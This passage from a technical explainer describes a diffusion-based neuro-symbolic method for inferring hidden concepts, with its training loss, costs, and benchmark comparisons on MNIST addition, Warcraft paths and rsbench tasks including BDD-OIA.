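3. The network runs again with this value as an additional input and now predicts that the second digit is 1.

If the program had drawn 1 for the first digit, the second would have been 0. Over many predictions, each valid pair appears half the time and the invalid pairs never appear. If the program revealed both digits after the first step, the invalid pairs would appear again.

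During training, the program draws a combination of concepts that fits the label and hides some of them. The first part of the loss trains the network to restore the hidden concepts. The second part is a weighted model count for each part of the label, given the concepts still visible. An ordinary circuit can compute this count because the network's outputs are independent within a step. The third part rewards the network for giving probability to several combinations of concepts.

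The added flexibility has drawbacks. The system runs the network several times for each prediction, then repeats the process and chooses the most frequent label. Drawing concepts that fit the label is NP-hard in general. A compiled circuit makes this efficient, but without one the system draws several candidates and keeps the one that violates the fewest constraints. The system also estimates the gradient from samples, which works well only if the label has separate parts that can each provide a signal. Performance depends heavily on the weights given to the three parts of the loss.

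On ordinary benchmarks, the method loses little or no accuracy. It reached 92.5% on four-digit MNIST addition, compared with 92.6% for A-NeSI. On 30×30 Warcraft maps, it found 97.4% of the lowest-cost paths, while A-NeSI combined with the score function estimator found 67.6%, and the method's results varied far less between runs.

### Label accuracy and concept accuracy on rsbench

van Krieken and colleagues also used three tasks from rsbench. MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd are versions of MNIST addition whose training data can't determine all the digits. Each cell again gives label accuracy, concept accuracy and calibration error for the concepts, in percent:

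| Method | MNIST-Half | MNIST-Even-Odd |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.2, 42.8, 69.4 | 70.8, 0.4, 81.0 |
| Semantic loss | 99.6, 42.9, 70.6 | 97.4, 0.3, 82.2 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2, 43.3, 36.8 | 92.0, 0.5, 28.8 |
| BEARS with semantic loss | 99.8, 42.9, 37.6 | 98.7, 0.2, 34.5 |
| Diffusion, entropy of all concepts | 99.1, 79.4, 37.9 | 97.5, 0.4, 20.9 |
| Diffusion, entropy of consistent concepts | 99.1, 71.2, 4.6 | 98.3, 20.3, 2.6 |

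With semantic loss, the network predicted 97.4% of the Even-Odd sums correctly but almost none of the concepts. Ensembles cut the calibration error by roughly half or more but barely changed concept accuracy, as expected, because they represent uncertainty without adding information.

The best-calibrated version of the diffusion model uses a circuit to compute the entropy of the concepts that fit the label, and maximizes it to keep probability spread across them. Neuro-symbolic entropy regularization minimizes a similar quantity so that the network concentrates probability on one valid output. On a task with shortcuts, minimizing entropy would probably make a network more confident in the wrong concepts.

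The labels don't favor the correct reading, so the diffusion models' higher concept accuracy must come from preferences built into the method or the network, which may not help on other tasks. Tests on data unlike the training set support this caution. The best diffusion model had higher label accuracy than DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half (28.3% versus 5.8%) but lower label accuracy on MNIST-Even-Odd (0.02% versus 7.3%).

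The third task, BDD-OIA, is to predict from real dashcam images which actions a car may take. DeepProbLog had the highest F1 score for actions, 63.7, against 61.7 for diffusion and 60.8 for the ensemble. The ensemble had the highest F1 score for concepts, 19.3, against 18.5 for diffusion and 10.4 for DeepProbLog. It also had the lowest calibration error, 16.0%, compared with 18.9% for diffusion and 38.9% for DeepProbLog. All three methods recognize the concepts too poorly for another driving system to reuse them safely.
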